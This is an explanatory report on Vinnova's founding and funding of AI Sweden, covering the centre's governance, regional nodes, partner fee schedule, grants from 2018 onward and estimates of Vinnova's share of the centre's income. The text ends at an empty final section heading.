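# Vinnova's Founding and Funding of AI Sweden

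## Why did Vinnova help to create a national AI centre?

AI Sweden is the Swedish national centre for applied artificial intelligence (AI), which means putting existing AI methods to use rather than looking for new ones, as basic research does. It opened in Gothenburg in February 2019 as AI Innovation of Sweden and brings together companies, universities and public bodies that want to apply AI. Organisations join as partners and contribute fees, staff time or other resources. However, the main funding at the start came from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, according to AI Sweden's *AI Innovation of Sweden officially launched* (2019).

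Vinnova is a government agency that gives grants for research and innovation and advises the government on innovation policy. According to Vinnova's *Artificial intelligence in Swedish business and society* (2018), it then had just over 200 employees and spent around SEK 3 billion a year (roughly €300 million), most of it through calls in which companies, public bodies and other organisations apply for money. *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes* (Burden, Stenberg and colleagues, 2023), a study from the state-owned research institute RISE, explains that the government sets an agency's objectives and budget and may give it special assignments, but has no power over its individual decisions. A minister could therefore announce a national AI centre, but Vinnova would decide whether to fund it.

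The money goes to Lindholmen Science Park AB, a limited company in Gothenburg that hosts the centre. The city of Gothenburg, Chalmers University of Technology and private firms own the company, and the regional authority, Region Västra Götaland, helps fund it. Burden and colleagues note that AI Sweden is formally a research project that Lindholmen coordinates.

### The problem in 2018

Vinnova's case for a centre began on 22 December 2017, when the government asked the agency to map how well Swedish industry and public services used AI, and what held them back. Vinnova published its findings in May 2018. It concluded that Sweden had skilled engineers, good networks and plenty of data, but that AI had made little practical difference in large parts of business and the public sector. Sweden's share of contributions to the 19 highest-ranked AI conferences had fallen to 0.6 percent in 2014–2017.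 The country ranked thirteenth in the world in AI patents and had lost half its share in smart transport and vehicles, an important field for a country with several large vehicle makers.

Those figures measure research and invention. To assess the use of AI, Vinnova had to rely more on existing studies and expert opinion. A 2019 survey by Statistics Sweden supported its judgement. Burden and colleagues report that 5 percent of companies with more than ten employees used AI, and 30 percent of those with more than 250.

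Vinnova explained the slow uptake as a vicious circle. A company that sees no clear business benefit in AI has little reason to recruit or train people who understand it, and without them it struggles to develop the uses that would show the benefit. Poor access to data makes both problems worse, since many applications need combined data from several owners, and the rules on ownership and privacy were unclear. Vinnova also counted a fragmented municipal sector and "few and unfocused" AI research and development initiatives among Sweden's weaknesses.

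The agency proposed building collaborative environments large enough to attract people from abroad, with shared data and technical infrastructure. It wanted the government to start before a national AI strategy was ready, and argued that the necessary joint effort would not happen without a special policy initiative. In a later account of its reasons, Vinnova added that the state had not coordinated its spending on AI research and innovation well enough, and that even Sweden's leading AI environments were small by international standards. It sought to overcome their small size by linking several regional sites, or nodes, under one national umbrella.

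The Swedish government adopted its AI strategy on 9 May 2018, according to its later decision on AI education. In *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation set the goal of making Sweden a leader in using AI, to benefit the country's welfare and competitiveness. The ministry named four conditions for reaching this goal: education and training, research, innovation and use, and a framework of rules and infrastructure. Under research, it called for strong applied research alongside basic research, and for close collaboration between business, the public sector and academia. Under innovation and use, it called for pilot projects, testbeds and environments where organisations could develop applications. The ministry also wrote that no part of society could manage the matter alone.

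A national centre fits this description well, but the ministry did not propose one in the document. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the strategy had no budget of its own and that Sweden has carried out its AI policy mainly through Vinnova. Burden and colleagues regard this as common Swedish practice, in which the government states a direction and funding for particular measures follows later, justified by the strategy. By February 2020, the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed the centre first among the measures that answered the strategy's call for applied research and testbeds.

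### A complement to WASP

Sweden already had one very large AI initiative, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), but the state had not started it. WASP dates from 2015 and gets most of its money from a private foundation, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. It pays for basic research, a graduate school and the recruitment of academics at Swedish universities. In November 2017 the foundation announced a further SEK 1 billion for AI, on top of about SEK 1.3 billion already granted, according to its *Strategic Initiatives*. Burden and colleagues found that by 2023 WASP had a budget of SEK 6.2 billion for the years up to at least 2031, with SEK 4.9 billion from the foundation and the rest from universities and industry.

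Research on that scale was already under way, but Vinnova thought much of the difficulty lay in using AI methods in real applications. To use machine learning, a hospital or manufacturer needs data in a usable form, legal advice on sharing that data, trained staff and some knowledge of what others have tried. Hiring more professors at a nearby university does not by itself provide these. In its 2018 report, Vinnova wrote that new collaborative environments should complement WASP and two other research funders, the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and the Knowledge Foundation. AI Sweden reported in January 2020 that Vinnova still regarded the centre as complementary to WASP.

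The people Burden and colleagues interviewed, among them a Vinnova director and the chair of WASP's board, recalled a consensus on how to divide the work. WASP would do the fundamental research, and the government would handle infrastructure, training for professionals, the coordination of scattered initiatives and the transfer of skills from the private to the public sector. Burden and Stenberg had taken part in Swedish AI policy work themselves and did not claim to be neutral. The size of Vinnova's first grant for running the centre is consistent with the interviewees' account. It was about half a percent of WASP's eventual budget, far too little to build a rival research programme but enough to pay for a meeting place and a staff.

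The division between the two was less clear in practice. WASP also exists to benefit Swedish industry, and the centre's first published goals included using large and unusual datasets to attract academic researchers.

### From announcement to opening

On 16 May 2018, a week after the government adopted the National Approach, Peter Eriksson, the minister for digital development, presented plans for an "AI Data Factory & Arena" at Lindholmen. According to AI Sweden's *Sweden will create a leading international environment for collaboration on AI* (2018), the site would house applied projects from different sectors alongside shared infrastructure for handling large amounts of data and training algorithms on them. The arena would be open to people working on technical products, finance, healthcare, public administration, law and art. It was due to open in the third quarter of that year.

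That left a few months to set up the announced centre. Vinnova's first payment was a grant of SEK 990,000 to Lindholmen for a prestudy, which ran from July to November 2018. The project's own summary, in Vinnova's *Prestudy national AI Center* (2018), lists large-scale stakeholder interviews, ten workshops, study trips, a market analysis and thirteen steering group meetings. The project produced a blueprint for the centre that covered governance, staffing, services, the budget and its sources, membership structure and contract proposals. It also drew up a partnership agreement and wrote two applications for base funding, one to Vinnova and one to Region Västra Götaland.

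Vinnova therefore funded a prestudy to prepare an application that would be submitted to Vinnova. The minister had announced the centre's location and host in May, so the prestudy did not have to decide them.

Vinnova approved the larger grant immediately afterwards, in December 2018. It provided SEK 30 million for the period to November 2021, under reference number 2018-04672. This was a base grant, which funded the centre as a whole rather than one defined project. It averaged SEK 10 million a year, a small part of the agency's annual spending of about SEK 3 billion. Further money would come from regional sources and the partners, as AI Sweden explained in *Vinnova confirms funding for AI Innovation of Sweden* (2018). In January 2020, Vinnova enlarged and extended its commitment.

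In the brief final report on the grant, published by Vinnova as *AI Innovation of Sweden* (2022), the project's members wrote that the centre had developed faster than expected and that the strategy had broadly succeeded. They also wrote that they had defined the centre's intended short- and long-term effects during 2020, and that checking progress towards them would be a task for later years. The centre had therefore been running for about a year before it decided what to measure, and the first grant ended without an assessment of whether it was achieving those effects.

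The planned opening slipped twice, first to the end of 2018 and then to early 2019. On 6 February 2019 Anders Ygeman, by then the minister responsible for digitalisation, opened the centre at Lindholmen. About 20 organisations had signed up as founding partners by mid-December, and on opening day AI Sweden counted more than 40. The ceremony also launched a Vinnova-funded Swedish translation of *Elements of AI*, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the Finnish consultancy Reaktor.

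### The founding partners and what they wanted

Nine organisations had been planning the centre since May 2018. AI Sweden's *Vinnova allocates funding to AI Innovation of Sweden* (2018) lists them as Chalmers, the University of Gothenburg, the drug company AstraZeneca, the car maker Volvo Cars, the truck maker Volvo Group, the vehicle technology companies Veoneer and Zenuity, Region Västra Götaland and Lindholmen itself. The group was heavily west Swedish and included five large research-intensive companies, four of them in the vehicle business. Organisations that joined later included the hygiene company Essity and SKL, the national association of municipalities and regions.

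The companies mostly hoped to learn from one another. Lars Stenqvist, Volvo Group's chief technology officer, told Just Auto that the company's AI experts would share their knowledge and in return get access to that of the other partners and international experts. Volvo had data from 850,000 connected vehicles and wanted to use more of it. Veoneer, which was developing driver-assistance systems, expected cooperation to speed up innovation and make AI tools more reliable, its research chief Ola Boström said in Just Auto's report on the company. Essity (2019) looked forward to exchanging ideas and resources to help its digital development.

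Public bodies had other reasons. Region Västra Götaland, which runs hospitals and public transport, joined as both a funder and a user, with its own staff on the premises. SKL wanted municipalities and regions to do more with AI. The universities also joined as partners. Akademiliv (2019), the University of Gothenburg's news site, described a centre for both innovation and research with a focus on practical applications. At the opening, Vinnova's director general, Darja Isaksson, spoke of a nationally cohesive structure, with Gothenburg as the first node.

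Local interest was strong as well. Gothenburg's business development agency argued that western Sweden knew its industries well but lacked top expertise in AI, above all in its universities. Its report forms part of *Återrapportering av uppdrag i handlingsplan 2018 från ägardialog med Business Region Göteborg* (2019), a paper for the board of the city's holding company, Göteborgs Stadshus AB. The agency said that competent people, data, computing power and outside funding were hard for any one organisation to assemble, and that even large companies would need help from academia and small firms. It recommended that the city join the centre. The city part-owned the host company but was still not a member four months after the centre opened.

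### Why a science park company?

Neither the minister's announcement nor the statement at the opening gave a reason for placing the centre in an existing company. The government could have created a new agency instead, as it did for a related task in 2018 with the Agency for Digital Government, which supports digitalisation in public administration.

Speed is probably a large part of the explanation. The minister had promised an opening within months, and Lindholmen already had premises, staff and the legal standing to receive a grant. Burden and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly described a feeling that something had to happen at once, and one compared the first years to learning to run while putting on one's shoes. Lindholmen was also one of the nine initiators, and its owners already included a city, a university and private firms, much the same mix that the centre hoped to attract.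 The centre would also have neighbours to work with, such as SAFER, which welcomed the arena in *Collaboration environment for Artificial intelligence is established at Lindholmen* (2018) as a source of better tools for its own traffic safety research.

The arrangement had a drawback. Unlike an agency, a project inside a company has no legal mandate or annual line in the state budget, and it must apply for money again when a grant runs out.

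### Who started it, and the change of name

Vinnova was "one of several initiators" of AI Sweden and has been the largest single contributor since the start, according to Vinnova's *Evaluation by AI Sweden, 2019-2024*, its introduction to a review from March 2026. AI Sweden's list of the nine initiating partners does not include Vinnova, and Zenuity described itself as "one of the instigators" in *Inauguration of AI Innovation of Sweden* (2019). These accounts are compatible if one separates the roles. Vinnova made the policy case and supplied most of the early money, the government gave the plan political backing, and a group of companies, universities and public bodies in western Sweden worked out what the centre would be.

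The centre had already begun using its present name when it announced it on 3 September 2020. AI Sweden (2020) explained that the shorter name emphasised channelling the whole country's engagement into greater use of AI, and that the centre had broadened its work during the year. The legal form did not change, and Lindholmen remained the coordinator and recipient of the Vinnova grant.

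## How does the partnership work, and what do partners pay?

AI Sweden is a project inside Lindholmen Science Park AB and answers to both the host company and a steering committee that its partners elect. According to AI Sweden's advertisement for a managing director in the spring of 2026, the director reports to the steering committee and, as a member of Lindholmen's leadership team, also to the company's chief executive. The job covers about 100 employees at six locations and several host organisations.

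### Who runs AI Sweden

Partners influence AI Sweden mainly through the Partner Forum, an annual meeting to which each partner sends one representative, whether it is a small startup or a region that pays SEK 1 million a year. According to AI Sweden's *Governance*, the forum appoints the steering committee and its chair from a nomination committee's suggestions, and decides on changes to the principles for collaboration.

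The steering committee has six to ten ordinary members, who serve one-year terms. Under the rules described in AI Sweden's *New Steering Committee elected* (2022), they could be re-elected for up to five years in total. The committee approves new partners, the strategic agenda and the overall budget, and it appoints the managing director. It also approves changes to the partnership model, including the fees, so the partners choose the people who decide what they pay. This protects them against sudden increases, but it could make fees hard to raise if other funding fell.

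Five of the committee's nine ordinary members in 2025/26 worked for companies (AI Sweden, 2025). Peder Blomgren of AstraZeneca was the chair, and the other four came from Volvo Group, the defence company Saab, the IT supplier Atea and the energy company Cloudberry. Two members came from the universities of Lund and Luleå, one from the Swedish eHealth Agency and one from Akavia, a professional association. After the forum's election in June 2026, the director of the Stockholm region and a senior physician-manager from Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg joined the committee.

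Members sit on the committee in a personal capacity, and their membership does not appear to make their employers partners. Luleå University of Technology's vice-chancellor had been on the committee since at least 2022, yet AI Sweden's *News* presented the university as a new partner in October 2026.

The rules reserve committee places for appointees from the main funding agencies, the host and the nodes, and for AI Sweden's own director or directors, so funders do not need to win an election. In late 2026 Fredrik Weisner represented Vinnova and Magnus Kjellberg represented Region Västra Götaland. Lindholmen's chief executive, Johan Löfvenholm, represented the host, and Pär Johansson of LTU Business represented the nodes. The published rules do not specify whether appointees vote. Either way, Vinnova has a representative present when the committee discusses the budget, and it also has influence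 through the terms of its grants.

AI Sweden's leadership changed twice in 2026. Martin Svensson, who had led it since its start, for some years as co-director, handed over in January to Annika Elfström, the operations and impact director. She became acting managing director while the search for a permanent one began (AI Sweden, 2026). Linda Palmgren, a board member and adviser with many years' experience as a chief executive, took over on 1 October, and Elfström returned to her earlier post.

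### The nodes and who pays for them

Vinnova wanted the regional nodes to do much of the practical work. The national umbrella would coordinate them and provide support that they all needed, such as advice on data protection law. Vinnova set four main conditions for a node:

- It must answer a research and innovation need that industry or the public sector has stated.
- It must have a physical meeting place.
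- It must have its own thematic strengths, though these may partly overlap with those of other nodes.
- It must be open to all and work as a national resource, sharing its infrastructure, data and expertise with the other nodes.

Örebro, one of the early nodes, shows how a region could meet these conditions with what it already had. The university and the regional authority opened an AI Impact Lab in the summer of 2019 to give companies and public bodies access to the university's researchers. Later that year, they agreed with AI Sweden to develop the lab into a node, with health as one of its themes, according to Örebro University's *Örebro to be AI node in national innovation initiative for applied AI*.

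The southern node, in Skåne, had to start with less. Lindholmen Science Park reported that Region Skåne provided SEK 1.5 million to start it, and that a local technology cluster, Mobile Heights, led a preliminary study funded by the region, Vinnova and AI Sweden. Innovation Skåne, a regional development company, has hosted the node since 2022. In November 2024, its staff (Malm, Xie and colleagues, 2024) wrote in *Södra nodens plan för 2025–2026* that Skåne still had no place where people from all sectors could meet and work together on AI. They planned to look into creating one but had no money to build it. The region did have a municipal AI laboratory in Helsingborg, so the node had some premises. Still, Vinnova seems to have treated its requirement of a meeting place more as an aim than as a strict condition.

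The same plan budgets SEK 4 million a year for the regional node. Region Skåne and the partner municipalities would pay SEK 1.5 million. The remaining SEK 2.5 million, over 60 percent of the budget, would come from two national agencies, Vinnova and Tillväxtverket (the Swedish Agency for Economic and Regional Growth).

Region Skåne's *Sammanträde i Regionala utvecklingsnämnden* (2025), the agenda for a meeting of its regional development committee, proposed that the region contribute SEK 750,000 a year if the other funders kept their commitments. If Vinnova withdrew, the region could withdraw too. The money would pay for both a renewed partnership with AI Sweden and greater regional capacity in AI, so it is hard to say how much of it is a partner's fee and how much is a regional grant.

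Support varies greatly between regions. In April 2026, Region Västra Götaland committed SEK 21 million over three years to AI Sweden and its Gothenburg hub (AI Sweden, 2026). That is SEK 7 million a year, more than nine times Region Skåne's contribution. Elsewhere, Vinnova has given project grants of SEK 3 million for the northern node from December 2022 to December 2024 (Vinnova, *AI Sweden – North node 2022–2024*) and SEK 2 million for Stockholm from January 2024 to June 2025 (Vinnova, *AI Sweden – Stockholm 2024–2025*). Both grants passed through Lindholmen. The northern team reported that setting up had taken longer than expected.

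### What each kind of partner pays

Every partner contributes each year in cash, in kind (such as staff time, computing power or data) or both. The table shows the main categories in AI Sweden's *Partnership model*, with fees updated for 2025.

| Partner | Cash per year (SEK) | In kind per year (SEK) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, by size | 100,000–500,000 | – |
| Global technology firms | 500,000 | 500,000 |
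| Regions | 500,000–1,000,000 | – |
| Municipalities | 100,000–400,000 | – |
| Government agencies | 150,000–250,000 | – |
| Universities and research institutes | – | 500,000 |
| AI startups | – | 100,000 |

Consultancies, investors and non-profit organisations have categories of their own.

A company with 600 employees would pay a fee of between SEK 100,000 and SEK 500,000, or about SEK 170 to SEK 830 per employee. That is modest for a firm that seriously intends to use AI. The time its staff spend on joint work is likely to be worth more than the fee.

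A municipality of 60,000 people would pay between SEK 100,000 and 400,000, or roughly SEK 2 to 7 per inhabitant. AI Sweden discusses the contribution case by case with municipalities of fewer than 50,000 people, which includes most municipalities in Sweden. In Skåne, Malm and colleagues planned separate training for municipalities that were unable to join and aimed to reach at least half of the county's 33.

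A university would contribute resources worth SEK 500,000, such as researchers' time, but no cash. Those resources may be just what a joint project needs, but AI Sweden cannot use them to pay rent or salaries. A university's contribution can therefore have the same nominal value as a large company's but a very different effect on the centre's budget.

Regions, which run Sweden's hospitals, pay the highest cash fees. Municipalities and government agencies also pay from public funds, so some of the income from partners is public money. The five organisations that joined in early September 2026 were two health agencies, a children's charity, a trade union and an employers' organisation.

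### What the fee buys, and what costs extra

AI Sweden offers its partners a network of more than 170 organisations and a neutral place to explore their needs. Much of the service comes through a partner manager, a staff member who agrees a plan of activities with each partner and helps carry it out. Malm, Xie and colleagues (2024) noted in *Södra noden*, their report on the southern node's first three years, that they had done this to varying degrees with different partners.

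One of the tools is a maturity assessment of how ready an organisation is to use AI and where it falls short. Region Skåne went through one and scored low, mainly because it had no common vision for AI. AI Sweden then helped it write an AI strategy, which the region adopted in October 2024. Partners have access to networks for startups, public bodies and legal experts, and to laboratories at the nodes. AI Sweden also offers them training, and in Skåne 100 employees of five partners completed its introductory course in study circles.

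Some of what partners pay for is also available to others. In 2024 the southern node worked with six municipalities, only three of them partners, on guidelines for generative AI. The group left the document about 80 percent finished so that each municipality could adapt it, and AI Sweden later made a version free for all Swedish municipalities. This follows the centre's motto, "invest together, share with many", and makes sense for a body with a national task and public funding, but it also gives organisations less reason to pay. A municipality that only wants the finished guidelines can wait for the free version. Partners also get personal guidance, contacts and a say in what AI Sweden works on next.

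The annual fee does not cover laboratory fees or investments in particular programmes or projects, which AI Sweden handles separately. Partners get the chance to join projects, but often at further cost. For example, Region Skåne helped to pay for municipalities in the county to take part in Svea, a digital assistant that AI Sweden is developing with about thirty public bodies. Six of the municipalities taking part were not on the southern node's list of partners at the time, which suggests that organisations can sometimes join a project without being partners.

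For the shared laboratory in Helsingborg, the city paid for the premises, and AI Sweden paid for hardware and software from its national budget, with help from the partners. The node and the national organisation then shared the running costs. Partners can also receive money, as Lund and Malmö did when Vinnova funded projects they had joined through AI Sweden's programme for municipalities and civil society.

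In an evaluation commissioned by Vinnova, the consultancy Ramboll found that partners' needs were so diverse that it was hard to design an offer with clear benefits for all of them. Ramboll also found that AI Sweden's scope and funding structure created some complexity. The fee schedule accounts for some of the differences between partners by charging smaller organisations less and accepting work in place of cash, but a hospital region and a five-person startup may still want different services.

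### How secure the income is

Since 2022 the partnership has followed the calendar year. It renews automatically unless the partner gives notice by the end of September, three months before the year ends. An organisation that joins in the second half of a year commits to the rest of that year and all of the next. For example, a company that joins in September 2026 is bound until the end of 2027, while one that joins in June 2026 can leave at the end of that year.

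Under these terms, AI Sweden can predict fairly well which partners it will have over the coming year, but not much beyond that. On 1 October, once the deadline has passed, the centre can count on its remaining partners for 15 months. By the following September, most of them are bound for only three more months. Automatic renewal helps because a partner has to act to leave, but it does not oblige any partner to stay longer.

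Public grants have tended to run for longer. Vinnova's commitment of January 2020 covered five years, and Region Västra Götaland's latest covers three. But a single decision can end a large grant, whereas AI Sweden would lose at most SEK 1 million a year in cash under the standard schedule if any one partner left. The greater danger is that many partners leave at once, for example if companies cut their budgets in a recession or public bodies come under the same financial pressure. AI Sweden needs longer commitments, and the 2026 advertisement for a new director was for someone who could secure long-term funding and find new sources of revenue.

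## Have partner fees replaced Vinnova's money?

Partner fees have not replaced Vinnova's funding of AI Sweden, although a common account is that they took over after Vinnova paid to start the centre. Vinnova's base funding rose from an average of SEK 10 million a year under the first grant to more than SEK 18 million under the second. Fee income has presumably grown too, since the centre has far more partners than in 2019, and it may now exceed the base grant. But fees supplied at most about two thirds of the money invested in AI Sweden in 2025, and probably much less.

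### What Vinnova has committed since 2020

In January 2020, when the centre had nearly 70 partners, Vinnova pledged SEK 100 million for 2020–2024 to support its long-term development. AI Sweden said the money would also let it invest more in its Data Factory, the shared technical platform for its projects.

A new base grant began in December 2021, immediately after the first grant, of SEK 30 million, ended. It provided SEK 91.975 million for the five years to November 2026, according to Vinnova's *AI Sweden 2022 and forward*. Vinnova has also given project grants. The table shows the pledge, the base grant and five of the project grants.

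| Period | Purpose | Type | Amount (SEK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 – May 2025 | AI in healthcare | Project grant | 25 million |
| 2020–2024 | The centre and its nodes | Pledge, January 2020 | 100 million |
| December 2021 – November 2026 | The centre as a whole (reference 2021-04223) | Base grant | 91.975 million |
| December 2022 – September 2023 | Increasing Partner value | Project grant | 1.5 million |
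| December 2022 – December 2024 | Northern node | Project grant | 3 million |
| January 2024 – June 2025 | Stockholm node | Project grant | 2 million |
| April 2024 – December 2025 | Data-Driven Organizations | Project grant | 15 million |

The healthcare grant, which appears in Vinnova's *Sweden provides Information driven, individually tailored and scalable, healthcare fueled by AI*, started in the centre's first year. Project funding is therefore not a late substitute for base funding. The Data-Driven Organizations project came much later and won its funding in an open call. It aimed to bring AI into regular operation faster, according to Vinnova's *Data-driven organizations*.

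Lindholmen coordinates the projects, but other participants may receive part of a grant, so the full amount is not necessarily income for AI Sweden. Participants may also have to contribute their own money. Data-Driven Organizations had 20 partners and a total budget of SEK 35 million, according to AI Sweden's *Impact report 2025*, so Vinnova's grant covered about 43 percent. The grant came from Advanced Digitalisation, which Vinnova runs with industry. The OECD puts the programme's budget at SEK 4.5 billion for 2023–2027, with industry providing about half.

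The table is also incomplete. Vinnova has co-funded the Svea assistant and LeakPro, a tool for testing whether an AI model reveals sensitive data used to train it. It also paid for the development of GPT-SW3, a large Swedish language model.

### Does the pledge overlap with the base grant?

The sums in the table add up to about SEK 238 million, but that total almost certainly counts much of the money twice. The pledge and the base grant both cover the 37 months from December 2021 to December 2024. Vinnova also made the pledge nearly two years before the base grant began, and a pledge like that has to be paid through a grant.

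Vinnova describes SEK 100 million as the total for the five years 2020–2024, and its grants are consistent with this. If Vinnova paid its two base grants at a steady rate, they provided about SEK 76 million in that period (SEK 19 million from the first and SEK 57 million from the second). Grants to nodes and projects could account for the other SEK 24 million.

The SEK 100 million pledge and the second base grant were probably much the same money. AI Sweden called the pledge "additional funding", which suggests that it came on top of the first grant. The second base grant and the three small grants for the nodes and for partner services total SEK 98.5 million, close to the amount pledged. The match may be a coincidence, since the base grant ran almost two years beyond the pledge period. Neither organisation explained in its announcement how Vinnova would pay the pledge, so the overlap is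 an inference from dates and amounts.

It is safer to count only grants and leave out the pledge. The two base grants come to SEK 122 million over eight years, and the five project grants add SEK 46.5 million, about SEK 168 million in total. This total omits Svea, LeakPro and other projects, so Vinnova's full support for AI Sweden's work has been greater.

### Who else pays

AI Sweden names four funders besides Vinnova: the Swedish Agency for Economic and Regional Growth, the European Regional Development Fund, Region Västra Götaland and the partners.

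Region Västra Götaland has contributed to both particular projects and the centre's core funding since 2019. According to AI Sweden, the region's latest commitment to core funding is SEK 21 million and lasts until March 2029. That is SEK 7 million a year, nearly 40 percent of Vinnova's average yearly base grant. The region intends the money for work with its own municipalities, companies and other organisations, so AI Sweden cannot treat it as a general replacement for national funding.

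EU money also reaches AI Sweden through research projects. One is OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 organisations are developing open language models for all the official EU languages. The participants share a budget of €34 million, part of which comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The project also has at least 10 million hours of processor time on European supercomputers, which is valuable for training models but can't be used to pay AI Sweden's salaries.

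Some money comes from international funders. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for a 2024 project in which students worked on AI for Swedish charities. In September 2026, AI Sweden announced that Google.org is also funding a programme, led by AI Sweden, to train 13,000 professionals in five countries. The Nordic Council of Ministers has granted DKK 30 million for a Nordic AI centre that AI Sweden has helped to establish, but the money is for the centre, not AI Sweden's general budget.

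Project participants also contribute money. In 2025, 55 municipalities, regions and government agencies took part in the Svea project and helped to fund it, and more than 65 others were due to join in 2026. Some partners therefore pay AI Sweden for both membership and a project. Counting all their money as "partner fees" would overstate what the fees bring in.

### How large is Vinnova's share?

According to AI Sweden, SEK 143 million "was invested in AI Sweden" in 2025. The centre reported non-cash contributions separately, so the figure appears to be cash. It combines all funders, so each one's share can only be estimated.

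The first estimate uses the base grant of SEK 91.975 million. Spread evenly over five years, that is about SEK 18.4 million a year, or 13 percent of the SEK 143 million. Vinnova may have paid more in some years than in others, but a moderate difference would not change the result much.

This estimate covers only the base grant. Three of the project grants in the table were also running in 2025. Again assuming even payment, Data-Driven Organizations accounts for SEK 8.6 million that year, healthcare for SEK 1.9 million and the Stockholm node for SEK 0.7 million. Adding them brings Vinnova's contribution to about SEK 29.5 million, or 21 percent of the total. The true share could be lower if much of the project money went to other participants, but it could also be considerably higher because the calculation omits Vinnova's grants for Svea and several other projects.

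Vinnova was the centre's main funder in 2019, but its share has since fallen to 13 or 21 percent. The share fell even though Vinnova's average base funding rose by 84 percent between the first grant and the second, so money from elsewhere must have grown even faster.

Vinnova says it has been AI Sweden's largest single contributor since the start, but it gives no amounts, and the evaluation behind this claim ends with 2024. The claim is plausible for 2025 too, because Vinnova's base grant alone is more than twice Region Västra Götaland's core funding and far larger than any partner's fee.

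Vinnova can be by far the largest single contributor even if more than 170 partners together pay more than it does. The evaluation therefore shows that Vinnova did not become a minor funder before 2025, but it does not show how Vinnova's money compares with all the fees combined.

### How much could the fees bring in?

AI Sweden's fee schedule makes it possible to calculate a ceiling.

The second estimate is of the highest possible fee income. It assumes that AI Sweden had 170 partners in 2025, including all 21 Swedish regions, and that each region paid SEK 1 million and every other partner paid SEK 500,000. The regions would have paid SEK 21 million and the other 149 partners SEK 74.5 million, for a total of about SEK 96 million, or 67 percent of the SEK 143 million. At least SEK 47 million must have come from something other than annual fees.

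Actual fee income must have been well below this ceiling. Many partners pay less than SEK 500,000, and some pay no cash at all. Not every region was a partner either, since Region Dalarna joined only in May 2026. The partner network also grew by 30 percent during 2025, so many of the 170 were not partners for the whole year.

To match Vinnova's base grant of SEK 18.4 million, 170 partners would need to pay an average of SEK 108,000 in cash, which is just above the lowest rate for companies. Even allowing for partners that pay no cash, fees quite likely now bring in more than the base grant. To match the estimated SEK 29.5 million from base and project grants together, the average would have to be about SEK 174,000. This is also possible, but it depends on how many large companies and regions pay the higher rates.

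If the average annual fee were SEK 200,000, for example, fees would total SEK 34 million. Adding Vinnova's SEK 29.5 million would still leave about SEK 80 million, more than half of the 2025 total, which would have to come from regional and EU funding, participants' payments towards projects, and Vinnova grants that the estimate omits. If the assumed average is roughly right, AI Sweden's income has grown more because of these other sources than because of annual fees.

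At least part of the fee income exists because Vinnova paid for some of the work that made the partnership larger and more attractive. Vinnova's *Increasing Partner value* describes a project that produced an online introduction for all partners, then more than 120, and expanded the centre's talent programmes. According to Vinnova, the northern team reported that more partners had joined as a result of its grant, and the Stockholm team listed national growth in the partnership of over 40 percent among its main results. These teams were reporting on their own work, and some organisations would surely have joined anyway.

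AI Sweden does not appear to want independence from Vinnova. In its submission to the government's research bill, AI Sweden (2023) argued that Sweden lacked sizeable investments in applied AI and called for Vinnova to distribute SEK 1 billion to the field. It also wanted Vinnova to develop a public-sector AI programme with a budget of SEK 500 million a year by 2028. Both proposals were for Swedish organisations in general, though AI Sweden would have been well placed to take part.

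### Did funding fall between 2024 and 2025?

In the centre's two latest annual reports, AI Sweden's *Impact report 2024* gives a figure of SEK 300 million and the report for 2025 gives SEK 143 million. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the centre's funding halved.

The SEK 300 million for 2024 is an estimate of total investment "through AI Sweden", including cash, partners' contributions and what the centre calls ecosystem engagement. For 2025, AI Sweden reported cash separately and estimated that time, infrastructure and other non-cash contributions added at least SEK 200 million. The closest equivalent to the 2024 figure is SEK 343 million or more. This suggests growth of about 14 percent, if AI Sweden valued non-cash contributions the same way in both years.

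Such contributions are hard to value. Participants spent about 43,000 hours at AI Sweden's events and seminars in 2024. At SEK 500 an hour, this attendance alone would be worth SEK 21.5 million, more than Vinnova's yearly base grant, and at SEK 1,000 an hour it would be worth SEK 43 million. The time may be very useful to attendees and their employers, but AI Sweden cannot use it to pay its expenses. Dividing Vinnova's cash by SEK 300 million would greatly understate the agency's share.

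### What follows the grant that ended in November 2026?

The base grant was due to end on 30 November 2026, and no decision on a successor was known by early December. None of AI Sweden's headlines from late May to 9 November was about a new Vinnova grant. Vinnova's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, updated on 9 October, still described the centre as one of the agency's AI initiatives but gave no amount or period for future support.

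Vinnova may still be funding AI Sweden, either through a decision it has not announced or through an extension of the existing grant. In 2020, by contrast, Vinnova made its five-year promise almost two years before the first grant expired.

AI Sweden would not run out of money at once if the base grant ended. Region Västra Götaland's funding continues until 2029, the remaining partners have committed for 2027, and existing project grants would continue. But losing SEK 18.4 million a year would be serious. On the rough assumption that an employee costs about SEK 1 million a year including overheads, the base grant pays for about 18 of the centre's 100 or so employees.

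Filling the gap with project money would also be difficult, because a grant for a healthcare project pays for work on healthcare, whereas a base grant can support the partner network, premises and the preparation of new applications. Other funders, such as Region Skåne, might also reconsider their funding.

AI Sweden's advertisement for a new director shows that the centre was aware of the problem by April 2026. The centre wanted someone with private-sector experience and "commercial drive" who would spend much of their time in Stockholm, close to decision-makers.

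The government's new AI policy does not appear to replace Vinnova's money. On 20 February 2026, the government presented a national strategy that aims to place Sweden among the world's top ten countries for AI and make it the leader in using AI in public administration. AI Sweden (2026) welcomed the goals but considered the measures announced so far insufficient and called for significant investment. The Swedish Government's *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the action plan for the strategy, includes better guidance for companies that need permits and an inquiry into how Sweden should adapt its laws to the EU's AI Act. There is no known grant to AI Sweden under the plan.

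The 2026 budget did include money that might benefit the centre indirectly. It funded an "AI workshop" to help public bodies develop and share AI solutions. It also increased Swedish co-financing for the EU's DIGITAL programme, which AI Sweden's *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025) described as crucial for Swedish participation in large European projects. The increase is SEK 100 million a year for six years from 2026, according to Vinnova's *Sweden steps up European effort on AI cybersecurity and digitalisation* (2026).

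That money is for Swedish organisations whose projects win approval under the EU programme. AI Sweden already takes part in OpenEuroLLM and could compete for more, but it has no guaranteed share. It would have to carry out the projects it won money for, and would still need other funding for the centre itself.

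## What has AI Sweden become, and what has it achieved?

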